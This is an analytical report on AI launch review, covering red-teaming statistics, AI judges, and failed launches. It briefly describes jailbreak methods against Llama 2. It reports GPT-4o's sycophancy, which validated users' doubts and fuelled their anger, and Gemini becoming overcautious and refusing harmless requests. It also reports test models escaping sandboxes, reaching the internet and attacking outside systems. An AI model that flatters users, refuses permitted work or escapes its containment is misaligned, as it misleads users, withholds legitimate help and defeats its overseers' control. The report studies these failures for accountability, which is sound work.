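The main example is an earlier study of two attacks on Llama 2, an older Meta chat model. The study concluded that the first attack was more effective because it succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, while the second succeeded on 31%. But the first attack had many more chances to get a harmful reply. It varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words, and collected eight replies to each request at each of 49 settings, or 392 in all. A scoring program then picked the most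 promising one. The second attack added a string of characters to each request, refined the string over 500 steps, and then got a single reply.

If each try independently has a probability *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁹², which is 98% when *p* is 1%. If all the requests are equally hard, a *p* of only about 0.6% is enough for a rate of 89%. So an attack that almost always fails on a single try could produce the higher score. The 31% attack might still be weaker, but the two rates aren't enough to tell.

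Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests, unchanged, to a smaller version of Llama 2 and collected 50 replies to each at a very random setting. They got at least one harmful reply for 83% of requests. In another study, the best of 17 specialised attacks scored 88% on the same model. The studies used different judges, so this comparison isn't exact either, but it suggests that much of a clever attack's apparent power can come from repeated tries.

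A launch requirement therefore has to state how many times testers try each request. Suppose a company allows an attack success rate of at most 5%. A feature that fails on 1% of single tries would pass if testers tried each request once. If they tried each request 50 times and counted any success, the rate would be about 39% and the feature would fail. The single-try rate is more useful for estimating how often ordinary users will run into a problem by accident, and the 50-try rate for cases where an attacker can keep trying.

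The test prompts also need checking. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged one of the set's ten prompts about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. A product team could improve its score on such a test by making its feature refuse harmless questions.

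Red teaming is still useful, because a single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the team can fix it without knowing the exact failure rate. Problems arise when a reviewer uses the measured rate to decide that one version is safer than another, or safe enough to launch.

### AI judges

AI judges, the language models that many teams use as graders, can mislead too. Suppose two assistants each give 500 harmful replies out of 1,000, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rates of harm could still be 46% and 60%. These errors would produce that result:

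| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful replies that the judge flags | 380 | 450 |
| Harmless replies that the judge flags | 80 | 150 |
| Measured rate of harm | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |

In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but seldom made that mistake with other models.

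A company can correct for such errors if people check a sample of the judge's verdicts on each feature. The estimated true rate is (*m* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*), where *m* is the measured rate, *d* is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and *f* is the share of harmless replies that it flags. For assistant A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or 50%. The result for assistant B is also 50%.

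False alarms cause more trouble when failures are rare, as they should be by launch. If a judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 2% of harmless ones, it would flag about 2.9% of replies from a feature with a true failure rate of 1%, and about 2.1% from a feature with a rate of 0.1%. Most of the flags would be false in both cases, so people would have to read the flagged replies before comparing the two features.

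Teams usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, but this can also go wrong. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial language models as judges of toxic text in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. In the first version of the paper, the judge selected by the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by allowing for reasonable disagreement.

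One cause is that human raters often have to answer yes or no when either answer would be reasonable. For example, raters might label 100 replies, 20 of them ambiguous, and happen to choose "not toxic" for all 20. A judge that gets all 80 clear replies right but calls the ambiguous ones toxic agrees with the raters 80% of the time. A second judge that matches the raters on the ambiguous replies but gets ten clear ones wrong scores 90%. The usual check would select the second judge, although it makes the worse mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

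Combining several people's ratings into one label can hide the same problem. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined AI judges of software engineering work, such as written summaries of code. When the human raters disagreed, AI judges compared against the combined label often looked as good as people or better. A company could report a judge's accuracy separately for cases where people agree and cases where they don't.

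### AI systems that review risk

Meta now uses an AI system to draft or review risk assessments for many launches. This is harder than grading a reply the system has been given, because it must also identify what a product team left out of its description. High agreement with human graders is therefore weak evidence that a model can review launches.

The human reviewer may also rely too much on the AI draft. To measure this, a company could plant one known risk in each of 200 product proposals, have one group of reviewers work alone and give a similar group the AI's drafts. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

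| | Found by reviewers alone | Found by reviewers with AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 130 risks that the drafts mention | 85 | 128 |
| 70 risks that the drafts omit | 35 | 22 |
| All 200 risks | 120 | 150 |

The drafts help overall, and a company that looked only at the total would probably adopt them. But the reviewers got worse at finding the risks that the AI missed, perhaps because a tidy draft made the work look finished. If those 70 risks include the most serious ones, the company could be worse off despite the higher total. It could ask reviewers to write down their own concerns before they see the draft, then rerun the trial to see whether that helps.

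## What failed and delayed launches show

Failed launches are the best public evidence of what gets past a company's checks. If outsiders know what the company tested before a launch, they can often work out why the problem got through. There may have been no requirement that covered it, a test may have measured the wrong thing, executives may have overridden a warning, or the problem may have been impossible to foresee. Companies seldom publish what they tested, but OpenAI did after it withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025.

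### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged in its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

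The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and users' feedback. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. One change added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

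Two changes that are harmless alone can do harm together. In a made-up example, the main score gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the honest reply 5 and the flattering one 9. If one change adds the users' score with a weight of 0.3, the honest reply still scores higher, 9.5 to 8.7. A second change that adds the users' score with the same weight would also look fine alone. With both changes, the weight is 0.6 and the flattering reply scores higher, 11.4 to 11.

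OpenAI tested the combined version on stored questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. It also had safety tests that could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A small group of users tried the update in an A/B test and seemed to like it.

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI already had a rule against it in the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on the subject. But OpenAI had not turned the rule into a launch test, although its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

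The A/B test was unlikely to detect the model's flattery, because people often enjoy being flattered. The test counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the model, and a model trained to please users tends to do well on a test of whether it pleases them. Testing with more users would have left this bias in place and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result.

OpenAI asks expert testers to talk to each new model and judge how it behaves, which it informally calls a "vibe check". Some testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style.

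Employees gave The New York Times a less forgiving account. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss this version's sycophancy, according to three employees. Four said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version every day. Both accounts could be true if the testers' discussion never became a formal finding. A launch form with a space for testers' concerns, and a named person who had to answer them, would have made the warning harder to overlook.

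OpenAI launched because trial users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The main failure was a missing requirement. The company also overrode its testers' unease, but this broke no rule because their opinion could not block a launch.

### The rollback

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched the results over the weekend. By Sunday it knew the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

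The rollback was quick, but the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. A rollback plan should therefore name a version the company has good reason to trust, which may not be the most recent one.

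OpenAI had received other warnings in March, when Altman and other leaders got emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. An update that lasted four days cannot explain all of these cases, which fit better with a fault that grew over several updates. A launch test that compares each version only with the previous one can miss such a fault, because each change may look small.

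### What became of OpenAI's promise

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to announce even small updates.

OpenAI added the tests fairly soon. Its safety document for GPT-5, released in August 2025, included results for sycophancy, but after that launch OpenAI still listed sycophancy among the problems it was working on. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) expanded the standard tests for future models to cover emotional reliance on the chatbot, as well as mental health emergencies other than suicide.

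It is less clear that a bad result will stop a launch. In August 2026 OpenAI updated ChatGPT again and published the test results in *GPT-5.6* (2026). In one test, simulated users held long and difficult conversations about self-harm with the model. The share of its messages that followed OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7% for the previous version to 90.1%, so the share that broke the policy tripled. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but launched the model because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during trials with real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the results differed.

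That decision is easier to defend than the one in April 2025. The simulated conversations were deliberately hard, so ordinary users should see far fewer bad replies. The trial measured bad replies rather than user satisfaction, and OpenAI disclosed the poor result.

Conversations about suicide are rare, so a trial may include too few to show whether replies got worse. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A trial with 100,000 users would include about 150 such people in a week. If the share who got a bad reply rose from 2% to 4%, the number would rise from three to six, which could easily be chance. Unless the trial was very large, it was a weak reason to discount the worse test result.

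OpenAI has been stricter about AI agents used inside the company. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced "blocking alignment evaluations" before staff could use the model widely as a coding agent, and paused work that did not comply with the new safeguards. Those tests address the harm a powerful agent could do, not flattery. For ordinary conversation, OpenAI has kept its promise to test more behaviour, but the August launch suggests that a significantly worse score still doesn't block an update by itself.

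### Gemini's images of people

Google's Gemini app began generating images of people in early February 2024. Google had adjusted the feature to avoid violent and sexual pictures and to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players. Showing a range made sense for a product used worldwide, but the feature also varied people's ethnicity where that was plainly inaccurate, as in pictures of German soldiers from 1943. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the images often downplayed or ignored white people.

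Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people about three weeks after launching the feature. In a public post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote that the adjustment meant to make Gemini show a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show ...". The model had also become more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

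Google therefore had a requirement for variety but seems to have measured it badly. If testers used only general requests, such as "a person walking a dog", a feature that varied the people in every image would get a perfect score. Testers also needed requests where variety would be a mistake, such as requests for people in a named historical setting or for a Black teacher. A team could score 100 requests of each kind separately, because a combined score could hide failures on one kind.

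Tests before launch could not have caught the growing caution because it developed later, so the team needed to repeat the tests while the feature was live. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before Google turned the images back on, which it did for some paying users that August.

### Apple's news summaries

In late 2024, Apple added AI summaries of notifications to its newest iPhones. Some of the news summaries were false. Users read under the BBC's logo that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing an insurance executive, had shot himself. Another alert named the winner of the darts world championship final before the match was played, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025).

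The BBC complained in December, but Apple did not respond until January, when it promised to make clearer that AI had written the summaries (BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*). A clearer label would not have told readers whether a summary was true. After more criticism, Apple disabled the summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software on 16 January 2025. The news agency AP noted that such changes usually reach all users several weeks after testing begins. Companies need a faster way to turn off a feature that can put false news on a phone's lock screen.

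Apple has not published the tests that its notification summaries passed. Language models were already known to make errors of this kind, so the company probably checked accuracy in some way. Its mistake may have been to apply the same standard to every notification, even though false news of a death matters far more than an error about a family dinner.

The software developer Simon Willison argued that language models should not summarize headlines without human review. Human review would have prevented most of the errors, but Apple's software wrote the summaries on each user's phone, where no editor could check them first. Excluding news apps from the start would have been simpler, and Apple did eventually exclude them.

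### Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In late December 2025 the social network X, which xAI owned, gave users a button to edit other people's pictures with Grok. Many used it to undress women in pictures, and some did the same with pictures of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

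On 9 January 2026, X first limited the editing function to paying subscribers, who could still make the pictures. Five days later, it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation.

xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic images of real people. However, a usage policy only tells users what they may not do, and the feature itself lacked an adequate safeguard. The danger was also easy to foresee. In August 2025 a journalist had found that xAI's video generator made topless clips of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. It is unclear whether anyone at xAI objected before the editing button appeared, so executives may have overridden a warning too. The EU's new ban on image editors without adequate safeguards now makes this check a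 legal duty there.

### Two withdrawals in July 2026

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator in its Meta AI chatbot. Users could put any adult with a public Instagram account in a picture by tagging the account. Meta turned this function on by default, so people who objected had to opt out. On 9 July the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to opt out, and Meta removed the function the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). The rest of Muse Image stayed available, according to SAN's *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature*.

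Reports differ on whether Meta would have told people that someone had used their pictures. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that Meta did not notify them, while Android Authority wrote that Meta had planned to notify creators. A notice would have come after the AI image was made, so it could not replace consent.

Under the FTC's order, Muse Image should have had a documented privacy review before launch. Meta's decision to exclude minors and private accounts suggests that someone considered the risks. The reviewers may have thought an opt-out was enough, or they may have objected and been overruled. The written review would show which, but it is not public.

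Google had a similar experience when it added image generation to Google Earth on 30 July. Users could zoom in on a real place and type what they wanted to see there. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026) suggested using the tool to reconstruct Pompeii or plan a lakeside cabin, and announced that it was available to web users worldwide that day.

Researchers and journalists quickly made fake news pictures with Google's AI satellite image tool. Henk van Ess, who investigates images online, asked it for several scenes, including a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza and a crash in Amsterdam. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* that NPR also easily made an image of a flooded US Capitol. Google withdrew the tool the day after launch.

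Google had safeguards. It said it blocked harmful topics, it put an invisible watermark in every image, and it never showed the images to other users on the main map. But someone who sees a screenshot on social media may not check it for a watermark. In its withdrawal statement, Google acknowledged that people "uniquely trust" Google Earth (quoted in full in Schenck, 2026, *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*).

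People could already make fake satellite images with other tools. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that fakes of a damaged US base in Bahrain appeared to combine Google Earth pictures with Google's AI. He worried that one button would make this much easier. Google could have foreseen the misuse from those earlier fakes. A specific launch requirement for features in products that people use to check facts would probably have led Google to consult investigators such as van Ess beforehand. A staged rollout would have limited the number of fakes, though Google might still have needed outsiders to recognise the danger.

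### Recall, a feature Microsoft held back

Microsoft's Recall takes frequent screenshots of a computer's screen so that users can search for something they saw. The company announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to release it on new laptops on 18 June. Security researchers tried an early version and found that it stored the text from those screenshots in an unencrypted database. Malware on the computer could have copied months of messages and other private information.

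On 7 June Microsoft promised to keep Recall off unless users turned it on, to encrypt the database and to require a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Six days later it postponed the general release. Its engineers then moved the sensitive data into a protected part of the system and let users remove Recall completely. Microsoft gave the new version to volunteer testers in November and released it generally on 25 April 2025.

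Recall's delay of about ten months was expensive and embarrassing, but it gave users a much safer product. The delay came after the public announcement, a stage that Google's launch planners had described as a possible point of no return. Reversing a launch that late is hard, but Recall is evidence that a large company can do it.

Recall is weaker evidence that Microsoft's internal review works. Outsiders found the fault after the company had announced a release date, so its earlier checks had either missed the problem or accepted it. Giving critics something to examine before most people could use Recall did work. Google and Meta gave critics no such opportunity with their July features, and public criticism began only once the features were live.

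### The launches that nobody hears about

These cases cannot be used to measure how well launch review works in general. Suppose two companies each propose 1,000 features. At the first, 100 of the features would cause serious harm, and reviewers stop or repair 90 of them. At the second, 12 would cause serious harm, and reviewers stop or repair two. Both companies then have ten public failures, although reviewers caught 90% of the harmful features at the first company and only 17% at the second.

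Public records of AI incidents have the same gap. OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, and that entry would probably not exist if a reviewer at Meta had made the feature opt-in a month earlier. Delays are also hard to see. Recall's delay is well known because the criticism was public, and OpenAI has said it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, but most companies have no reason to announce that a feature is late because it was unsafe.

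Failures in famous products are also more likely to become known. A false headline on an iPhone reaches the BBC within days, while an equally inaccurate summary in a little-used business tool may annoy a few customers for years without being reported.

In hindsight, a sycophancy test seems an obvious requirement, because ChatGPT flattered millions of people. Before the launch, it was one of many personality tests the company could have run, along with tests for coldness, excessive length and needless warnings, and a company that required every possible test would launch very little.

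One way to reduce this bias is to look for warnings from before the launch. OpenAI had its own rule and its testers' doubts, and Google could have known about the Bahrain fakes. These warnings make the failures look avoidable, but few people look for similar warnings before launches that went well. The unease of OpenAI's testers in April 2025 was a strong reason to wait if they rarely feel uneasy about updates, but weak evidence if they feel that way about half of them. OpenAI could count how often its testers' doubts turn out to be right.

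### Cases by type of failure

Meta's chatbot standards belong in a separate category, because staff could follow them and still cause harm. None of the cases was clearly unforeseeable. The closest is the combined effect of separate changes to GPT-4o, but a test for sycophancy could have caught the result even if nobody had predicted the cause.

| Type of failure | Case | Company's response | Confidence in the classification |
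|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | GPT-4o update | Began a rollback after four days | High, since OpenAI admits it had no launch test for sycophancy |
| Missing requirement | Grok's image editing | Blocked the main misuse after about three weeks | Medium, since any internal objections are unknown |
| Missing requirement | Google Earth's image generator | Withdrew it after one day | Medium, since Google had some filters but has not described its tests |
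| Badly measured | Gemini's images of people | Paused them after about three weeks | Medium, since Google explained the fault but not the tests |
| Badly measured | Apple's news summaries | Disabled them about a month after the BBC complained | Low, since Apple's tests are not public |
| Overridden | Bard | Launched it as an experiment despite the reviewers' assessment | Medium, since accounts of who decided differ |
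| Harmful rule | Meta's chatbot standards | Removed the passages about children after Reuters asked | High, since Meta confirmed the document |
| Harmful rule or overridden | Muse Image's tagging | Removed it after three days | Low, since the privacy review is not public |
| Caught before general release | Recall | Redesigned it over about ten months | High, though outsiders found the fault |
| Impossible to foresee | None of these cases | | |

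## Whether developers have kept their commitments

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model so far, but two weeks later it had still not published a model card, the public document that states a model's limits and how its developer tested it. At that point, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed to three promises that Google seemed to have broken. At the White House in 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report on each major new model, including the adversarial tests used to judge the model's "fitness for deployment". It had made similar promises under the G7's Hiroshima code later that year and at the Seoul summit in 2024.

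Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Fortune that companies unable to keep such basic promises were releasing models too quickly. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said that nobody would put a car or a plane on the market and look into its safety afterwards. Like Google, OpenAI had fallen short, publishing the safety document for its deep research tool weeks after launching the tool.

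Google replied that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that the model card was "forthcoming". It also told TechCrunch that it considered the model an experimental release and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published the card later in April.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a launch, and Google's own engineers have used the word in ways that support both sides. Their reliability team counted any externally visible change as a launch, while their launch plans separate alpha and beta stages from general availability. But the promise to the White House covered public releases and made no exception for experiments. People can misuse an experimental model on the day it appears, and Google's reading would let a company postpone the report for as long as it called the model experimental. Google's argument is stronger for a small trial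 with selected testers, because the trial produces some of the evidence that belongs in the report. A short report on the first day and a fuller one at general release would have informed the public promptly and left time to gather that evidence.

The missing card is good evidence that Google broke a promise to publish, but weak evidence about Google's testing, since the company may have run every test it should have. Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model.

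### Scores against the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the eight commitments by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company red-teams its models and whether it reports their limitations. Two researchers answered every question separately, using only what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

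The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with four, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

One question, which comes close to launch review, was whether a company gives its trust and safety team adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection earned the point, because they had built trust and safety assessments into their pre-launch process. OpenAI had the highest total despite missing this point. Microsoft missed it too, although its reviewers had been handling sensitive cases since 2019. A high total is therefore weak evidence that anyone at the company can stop a launch.

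The main weakness is that a company can get a zero either because it did nothing or because it published no evidence. Suppose companies A and B each do 20 of the 30 things, but A publishes evidence of all 20 and B of only ten. Company C does ten and publishes evidence of them all. A scores 67%, while B and C both score 33%, although B does twice as much as C.

Some silence is reasonable. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and a company may not want to tell thieves how it guards them. (The average for this commitment appears as both 17% and 22.9% in the paper. Only the lower figure is possible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

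Scores can also be too generous. Several companies got full marks for watermarking sound and images because they made no models that produce them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations. Eight months after the study's cut-off, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed "sensual" chats with children. The researchers could not have considered those rules, and they had already decided not to use leaks.

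### Trackers of the Seoul promises

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and any company that published nothing by then broke that promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories that month and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

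METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, includes companies that signed the commitments later. In a version from about March 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks and six, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had not. IBM and Samsung had published other documents about their AI practices. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no full framework in mid-2026.

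A published framework may commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere lowest with 8%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could raise their scores substantially by adopting what competitors have already written.

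Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and they often don't specify who makes the final decision or has a veto. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. An outsider would have trouble finding a sentence in such a framework that a company had clearly broken.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of companies' frameworks, so a careless company with a detailed framework would score higher than a careful one with a terse framework. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share evaluation results. They all worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They disclose this and have published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check G42's.

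### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June from company documents, news reports, outside tests and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

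No company scored above a C+. The three scorecards measure different things, so the fall in OpenAI's score from 83% to 33% doesn't mean the company became less safe.

| Company | White House promises, to the end of 2024 | Text of safety frameworks, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
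| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Had not signed | 16% | F |
| Apple | 13% | Not graded | Not graded |

The index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. At xAI, they found no procedure that connects a dangerous test result to a deployment decision. They wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

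The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Its survey fills some of the gaps, but only five of the nine companies answered, and nobody checked their answers against internal records.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute also campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safeguards. This objection is partly valid for the grades on deployment, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

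The index's limited coverage is a larger problem for assessing launch review. It leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, which offer AI features to enormous numbers of people. Its indicators mostly concern models and company policy, so Google could improve its grade without changing how it checks new Gmail features.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Scorecards can miss what a company does when something goes wrong. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal test of its hacking skills. OpenAI isolated its research systems more tightly and monitored its models more extensively. It expected the extra monitoring to add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored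 work.

OpenAI paused work again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited internet access. It disclosed the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which also described its new reviews between the stages of research, staff use and public release.

Both pauses halted expensive work because of risk, and OpenAI didn't wait for its competitors to stop too. This is evidence that companies will sometimes slow down voluntarily. But both pauses affected the research stage, and each followed an incident. Neither involved a reviewer blocking the launch of a finished product.

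A training pause is in some ways easier to order than a block on a feature. A few senior people can stop one large run, and customers can keep using the existing models. The disruption comes later, as a delay to an unannounced product. Blocking a feature may mean cancelling an imminent launch event, disappointing a customer who has signed a contract and overruling a vice president with a target to meet. A large company must also be able to block features in hundreds of separate teams, most of which never deal with its top leadership.

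Launch gates and training pauses also protect against different risks. An agent that escapes from a test can harm outsiders before any launch, so a launch gate would come too late. A training pause would not stop an email assistant built on a model released months ago from leaking documents. OpenAI's statement that it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards is therefore closer to evidence about launch review than either pause is, though OpenAI has released much less detail about that delay than about the pauses.

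One of OpenAI's new rules would work well as a launch gate. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, the flagged process stops. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas many launch reviews put it on the person who wants to stop.

### The European inquiry

The first big test of the EU's enforcement powers also concerns testing before launch. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies had told the European Commission about the incidents before they became public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext.

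The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies that month, its first move under the law. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said its requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use models.

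On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could begin in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, so it has not accused either company of breaking the law. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

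The companies have a serious legal argument because the AI Act exempts research. Some lawyers say this exemption covers testing before release, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The exemption makes sense for ordinary experiments, where mistakes stay in the laboratory and required paperwork would mostly waste researchers' time. That reasoning no longer holds once an agent has broken into another company's computers. But a court has to apply the exemption as written, and the lawyers may be right. If they are, the law would apply only from release, and companies would gain more from arguing, as Google did over Gemini 2.5 Pro, that an early version doesn't count as a release.

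In either case, the public would learn little about ordinary features from a formal investigation, because it would examine how two developers contain and test their models.

### Fines under SB 53

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report by the day it releases a new frontier model, which gives the state a more direct way to punish a missing report. A gap like the one in 2025 could now lead to a legal dispute instead of bad publicity. The state can also fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

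The fines are also small. For a developer with $10 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be $300 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. A $1 million fine would probably matter less to such a company than the public finding that it had broken its own safety rules.

### How an outsider could verify launch review

An auditor would need access to the company's release system and freedom to choose which launches to examine. For each launch in a random sample, the auditor could check whether the required approvals came before the first outside user had access, whether the company tested the version it released, and whether someone had signed a waiver for anything missing.

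The auditor doesn't need a large sample. If 5% of a company's launches skipped a required approval, a random sample of 60 launches would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% did, the chance would be 45%, and the auditor would need about 300 launches to reach 95%. A company that reviews 2,500 features a year could manage either sample size.

Illinois's audits of large frontier developers, which begin in 2028, should help show whether companies follow their frameworks for severe risks, but they will probably not cover the approval records for a feature such as an email assistant. The audits' reliability will depend largely on who conducts them. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies whether their outside evaluators have financial, governance or commercial ties to them, and audit reports should disclose whether the auditors have such ties.

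The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, covers how developers must let the Commission examine a general-purpose model and how the Commission appoints independent experts. Examining a model can show the experts how it behaves, but they would also need emails, test logs and approval records to find out whether a developer ignored a reviewer's objection.

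Companies could publish counts of refusals, delays and waivers without revealing trade secrets, but they would first have to agree on what to count, such as whether a proposal withdrawn before the final review is a refusal. An auditor could check the published numbers against records in the release system and look for abandoned launches.

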